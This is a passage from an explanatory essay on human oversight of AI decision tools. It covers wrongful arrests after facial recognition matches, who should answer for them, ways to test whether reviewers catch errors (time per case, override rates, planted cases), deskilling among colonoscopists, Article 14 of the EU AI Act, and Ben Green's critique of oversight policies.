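A rule that a match is "only a lead" limits how a detective can use it. As the complaint describes it, Florence's policy didn't specify what evidence a detective must add, who must check it, or what the judge issuing the warrant must know. A detective who compares the photographs and feels sure might honestly believe he has confirmed the lead. A better rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

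| Further step | What it adds to a match |
|---|---|
| The detective compares the photographs | Little, because the software has already selected for resemblance |
| A witness picks the candidate from a set of photographs | Little, for the same reason |
| A second program finds the same person | Some, but a close lookalike could mislead both |
| Phone or number-plate records place the candidate near the scene | A lot |
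| Records place the candidate somewhere else | A lot, and they may clear the candidate completely |

Asking a witness is the most misleading of these steps, because it seems to add a second person's judgement. If the software has found an innocent man who looks very like the culprit, he will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the photographs the witness is shown. This happened to Williams when a security contractor picked him from a set of photographs. She hadn't been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

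Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting someone solely on the basis of a facial recognition result or a photo lineup that directly follows one. Police may not hold such a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

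Under Detroit's rules, Kilmer would have needed other evidence tying Osorio to the cheque. He could have looked for any sign that Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, had been in Kentucky that day. Still, nobody has shown that the rules have reduced wrongful arrests in Detroit, and there are too few known cases to tell. The word "independent" could also be abused, since a detective could cite a weak fact, such as a candidate's old conviction for fraud.

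Detectives should also have to tell the judge about the match. Tolbert's lawyers compared it to an anonymous informant, and the trial judge agreed that it couldn't support the warrant and excluded the evidence, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the match was one part of a larger investigation and was supported by ordinary detective work, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. If so, it is hard to see why the detective didn't tell the judge about the match. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

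### Other people arrested after a match

Osorio's arrest is one of more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026).

Angela Lipps was looking after four young children in Tennessee in July 2025 when US marshals arrested her at gunpoint. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of a series of bank frauds after AI software linked her to them. She spent six months in jail, and in September 2026 she sued the city and a detective, as Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. She is seeking $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

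Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman, was arrested after facial recognition software identified him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a summary by the ACLU of Florida, the civil liberties group that represents him, lists what the police left out of their warrant application. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told the police he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate records had found no sign of his car nearby. The police had apparently looked for independent evidence, found that it pointed away from Dillon, and not told the judge.

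We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many arrests American police make after a facial recognition match, or how many of those are correct. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be 1.4% of 1,000 arrests, but 0.014% of 100,000. The count of wrongful arrests is also too low. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that police may write only that they identified the suspect "upon review of surveillance footage", so a defendant may never learn that software was involved.

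Known victims also tend to be people who could prove their innocence. Osorio and Dillon both lived far from the crime. Someone who lives two streets from the bank and was home alone that afternoon might plead guilty to get out of jail and never be counted.

### Whether it is fair to hold the detective answerable

Others besides Kilmer could have prevented Osorio's arrest. A judge approved the warrant, prosecutors brought the charges, and a company supplied the software. Osorio may seem to be putting the detective in a moral crumple zone.

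But on the facts alleged, Kilmer had much more control than the operators Elish describes. He had the bank's picture, both candidates and a policy that warned him not to rely on the match. Nobody made him choose Osorio. The man at the bank had left without any money, so there was no obvious emergency, though we don't know how many other cases Kilmer was handling or how well the department had trained him. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, discusses the danger that police will surrender their judgement to systems that have no agency. Kilmer may have done this, but he was free to judge for himself.

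The judge who issued the warrant had less information. Judges mostly see what the police choose to tell them, and they don't spend long on it. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of Utah warrants, found that judges approved about 98% of applications and spent a median of about three minutes on each. A judge who reads that a detective has "identified" a suspect has no particular reason to ask whether software did it. The judge's approval is therefore a weak check, and an officer who leaves out the match is more responsible for the result. Before charging Osorio, prosecutors could have asked how Kilmer identified him, but it isn't known whether they did.

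Osorio couldn't easily sue the judge or the prosecutor, because judges have absolute immunity for their rulings and prosecutors have it for their decisions to bring charges. That is partly why the detective is a defendant.

A supplier that advertises its matches as leads can say that the police misused them. It should still answer for how often its software returns the wrong person, which no single detective can measure. But unlike suppliers that score job candidates, it usually hasn't taken over its customer's decision, because the detective still has to swear to the facts before a judge.

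The police department most deserves to share the blame. It bought or allowed the software, wrote the policy and could have required a second officer to check for independent evidence. But an American city isn't liable merely because its officer violated someone's rights. The victim has to show that the city's own policy, custom or inadequate training caused the violation. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) therefore focuses on what officers in Reno, Nevada, had learned about the technology. A policy that matches are "only a lead" can help a city in court even if nobody enforces it, because the city can say that the detective broke the rules.

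Other plaintiffs have sued senior officials too. Reid sued the sheriff as well as the detective, arguing that the sheriff had no adequate policy on facial recognition. Dillon is suing a city, two officers and two sheriffs, including the sheriff whose office runs the statewide search system. He wants policy changes as well as damages. Policy changes could protect other people, while damages from one detective might only make that detective more careful.

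In practice, the detective probably wouldn't pay the damages either. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in a 2014 study that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in police misconduct lawsuits. Kilmer would still have to explain under oath why he chose Osorio instead of the other man, which nobody has yet explained to Osorio.

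## How to tell whether human review works

Osorio's lawsuit may eventually show why a detective chose him, but an organisation can find out whether its reviewers are checking anything without waiting for a lawsuit. The easiest thing to measure is how much time they have.

### Seconds per case

The calculation needs only two numbers:

seconds per case = 3,600 × reviewer hours ÷ cases

A recruiter with 90 minutes to review 300 scored applications has 18 seconds for each. Suppose an application is 800 words long, including the CV and written answers. An adult reading at a fairly typical 240 words a minute would need 200 seconds to read it once, and would get through about 70 words in 18 seconds. Reading all 300 applications would take nearly 17 hours.

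An average review time can hide very short reviews. If the recruiter spends three minutes on each of 20 promising applications, half an hour remains for the other 280, or about six seconds each. An employer should look at the time logged for each case, especially the rejections. The log gives only an upper limit on reading time, because a recruiter can leave a file open without reading it.

Reviewers who are short of time have to choose what to check, and they don't always choose well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for borderline grades or for the AI's weaknesses. They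 also liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would leave the hardest ones to the AI.

The recruiter could instead use the 90 minutes to read 27 randomly chosen applications properly. If the software is wrong about 8% of the 300 applicants, it has made 24 mistakes, and the sample will contain about two of them. Sampling can reveal that the software has a problem, but most of the applicants it misjudges still get no review. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure.

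### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a tool recommends a decision in each of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 80. Two reviewers each see all 1,000 cases and override 50 of the recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Tool's errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Errors left | 80 − 45 + 5 = 40 | 80 − 5 + 45 = 120 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but Reviewer A halves the number of errors and Reviewer B increases it by half.

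A minimum override rate wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it without looking at the cases. A reviewer who overrode 50 cases at random would correct about four errors and introduce about 46 new ones, leaving 122 errors, almost exactly Reviewer B's result. But some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Frequent agreement with a poor tool is a reason to investigate, but the organisation can't infer from it what the investigation will find.

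### Planting cases with known answers

To tell the two reviewers apart, the organisation needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It could plant 20 cases with wrong recommendations among the 1,000. If the reviewers treated these like the tool's real errors, Reviewer A would catch about 11 and Reviewer B about one, a gap too large to be chance.

Planted errors don't show how often a reviewer overrides correct recommendations. The organisation could plant correct recommendations too, but Reviewer A overrides only about 0.5% of these and Reviewer B about 5%, so it would need a couple of hundred to see the difference clearly. It takes less work to have an expert recheck some of the overrides. In a sample of 20 from each reviewer, about 18 of Reviewer A's overrides would be right, compared with about two of Reviewer B's.

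Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already work with planted cases. The EDPS describes a technique called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed one. This tests screeners and keeps them alert.

Testing reviewers with planted errors can still mislead. If a planted error is obvious, catching it shows only that the reviewer is paying minimal attention. If the tool makes one real error in 1,000 cases, planting 20 more makes errors about 20 times as common, and reviewers may look harder than usual. The organisation must also make sure that a planted case never takes effect.

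Some decisions have no clearly correct answer, which limits what planted errors can test. An employer can create a test application that contains a certificate the software has marked as missing. A court can't create a test case in which the correct bail decision is beyond dispute, so it can plant only factual mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else.

### Changing what reviewers see, and when

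If reviewers miss too many errors, the organisation can change how they receive the tool's output, for example by having them record their own judgement first. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they hadn't yet formed a view, rather than out of deference to a computer.

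Recording a judgement before seeing the output also lets the employer check how often the output changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the recruiter with 300 applications would again need 17 hours. People may also stick to their first answer when it is wrong, as most of the clinicians did in Mastrianni's simulated emergencies.

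In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They asked some participants to decide first, made others wait for the advice, and showed it to others only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer can expect complaints and attempts to click through the steps.

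Explanations are more popular with lawmakers, but the evidence for them is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Barot adds that the clinicians did about equally well with and without recommendations, and worse than the system alone either way. But a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

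These results make sense if an explanation helps mainly by making an error quicker to find. A recruiter can check "No nursing licence found on pages 1 to 3" by reading those pages. An explanation such as "Low adaptability, based on tone" may make the score sound more convincing, but it gives the recruiter nothing to check.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, preferably judging the case without knowing the first one's answer, as in German breast screening. But this takes more work. If the employer still has only 90 minutes of staff time for 300 applications, having two recruiters review each application cuts the time per review from 18 seconds to nine.

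None of these measures gives reviewers a reason to object to a recommendation that suits their employer. The EDPS reports a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants recruiters to catch discrimination therefore has to make that part of their job, and should test them by planting biased recommendations as well as factual mistakes.

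Finally, an organisation can withhold the output in some cases, as Dane County did, to see what its staff would have decided alone. This also shows whether they can still do the work without it.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

A doctor performing a colonoscopy guides a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

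In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

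| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although the AI seems helpful if we compare only the last two rows of the table. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group may have got worse at working without it.

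The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because the centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

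The drop was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of it. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Some of those high rates may have been luck, in which case they would have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these matter more for preventing cancer.

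A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but without it they did no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

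The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, but the Polish doctors still had it on other days. The Polish doctors may have come to wait for its marks and searched less carefully when none appeared, without forgetting how to search. Osmani makes a similar point and doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months.

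A bad habit still matters for oversight, because a doctor who waits for the AI's marks won't find the adenomas it misses. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. They also argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful if the AI does that part of the job reliably and doctors put their attention to better use. In a reply to the letters, three of the Polish study's authors describe the study as generating hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

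Practice without AI may harm some patients. The 2.9-point difference between the Polish examinations with and without AI could be due to chance. If it is real, switching AI off for 100 patients would leave about three with adenomas that the doctor would otherwise have found. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, though it may not reproduce how doctors behave with a real patient.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

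Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in medicine, hiring, policing and courts, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. As Barot puts it, oversight has to provide a genuine alternative to the system's output.

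For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police from it.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the UK's test of meaningful involvement, it covers how the system is built as well as what the reviewer does. But Article 14 doesn't specify a minimum review time or how many errors an overseer should catch. An employer could use a recruitment tool with a clear warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and still give its recruiters 18 seconds per application. Making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much, since research has found that it persists even after people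 receive training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which gives employers more time to prepare, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

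### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green found that they assume, without offering evidence, that people can oversee algorithms, and thinks this assumption is mistaken.

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency may be able to avoid them by adding a person who approves everything. Others require that a person be free to depart from the output, but Green argues that people usually use this freedom badly. For example, police in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers understand the algorithm and don't rely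 on it too much. Green objects that explanations often make people trust wrong outputs more, and that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises without noticing.

There is also reason to expect reviewers to struggle. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that it is harder to judge whether a prediction is good than to make one.

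Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad tools acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when people criticised it. An agency that does this can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, the use of misleading environmental claims. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that one did.

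Green would require an institution to justify an algorithm before using it. The institution would first have to show that the use doesn't warrant an outright ban, which Green believes police facial recognition does. It would then have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. A reliable algorithm could largely take over decisions that follow clear rules. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone would decide. In all other cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

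The institution would also need evidence that its reviewers can do what it asks of them. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, then on the professionals who will use it, and monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval.

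### The strongest reply to Green

Green's evidence shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, but it doesn't show that they can't do it well. Many of the failures happened where reviewers had little time, had no separate information or had a reason to agree with the algorithm. The judge in Dane County, who had other evidence, made fewer mistakes than the tool would have alone. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and that it can help to have people decide before they see the output.

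Institutions can't fully replace reviewers either. An agency approves a tool based on its average performance, which doesn't help an applicant whose certificate the software has misread. That applicant needs someone who can open the file and change the result. Green partly accepts this, and doesn't propose letting algorithms run without human oversight.

Public approval can also become a formality, for instance if a council passes a report that few of its members have read. The legal scholar Johann Laux therefore proposes designing oversight on the assumption that everyone involved may be mistaken or biased. As the EDPS describes it, Laux's proposal includes Green's written justification and adds that overseers should serve limited terms, several people should share important decisions, and those affected should be able to go to court. Organisations would also have to publish how well their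 overseers perform in tests.

This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't answer all of Green's argument. Someone who believes the police shouldn't use facial recognition at all won't be reassured by a detective who checks the matches carefully. The reply also strengthens Green's case for evidence. If human review works only under certain conditions, an organisation that relies on it should have to show that its own reviewers work under those conditions and catch errors.

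A small employer can't run a trial like Dane County's before it buys recruitment software, but it could plant 20 wrong scores among the first month's applications and count how many its recruiters notice.
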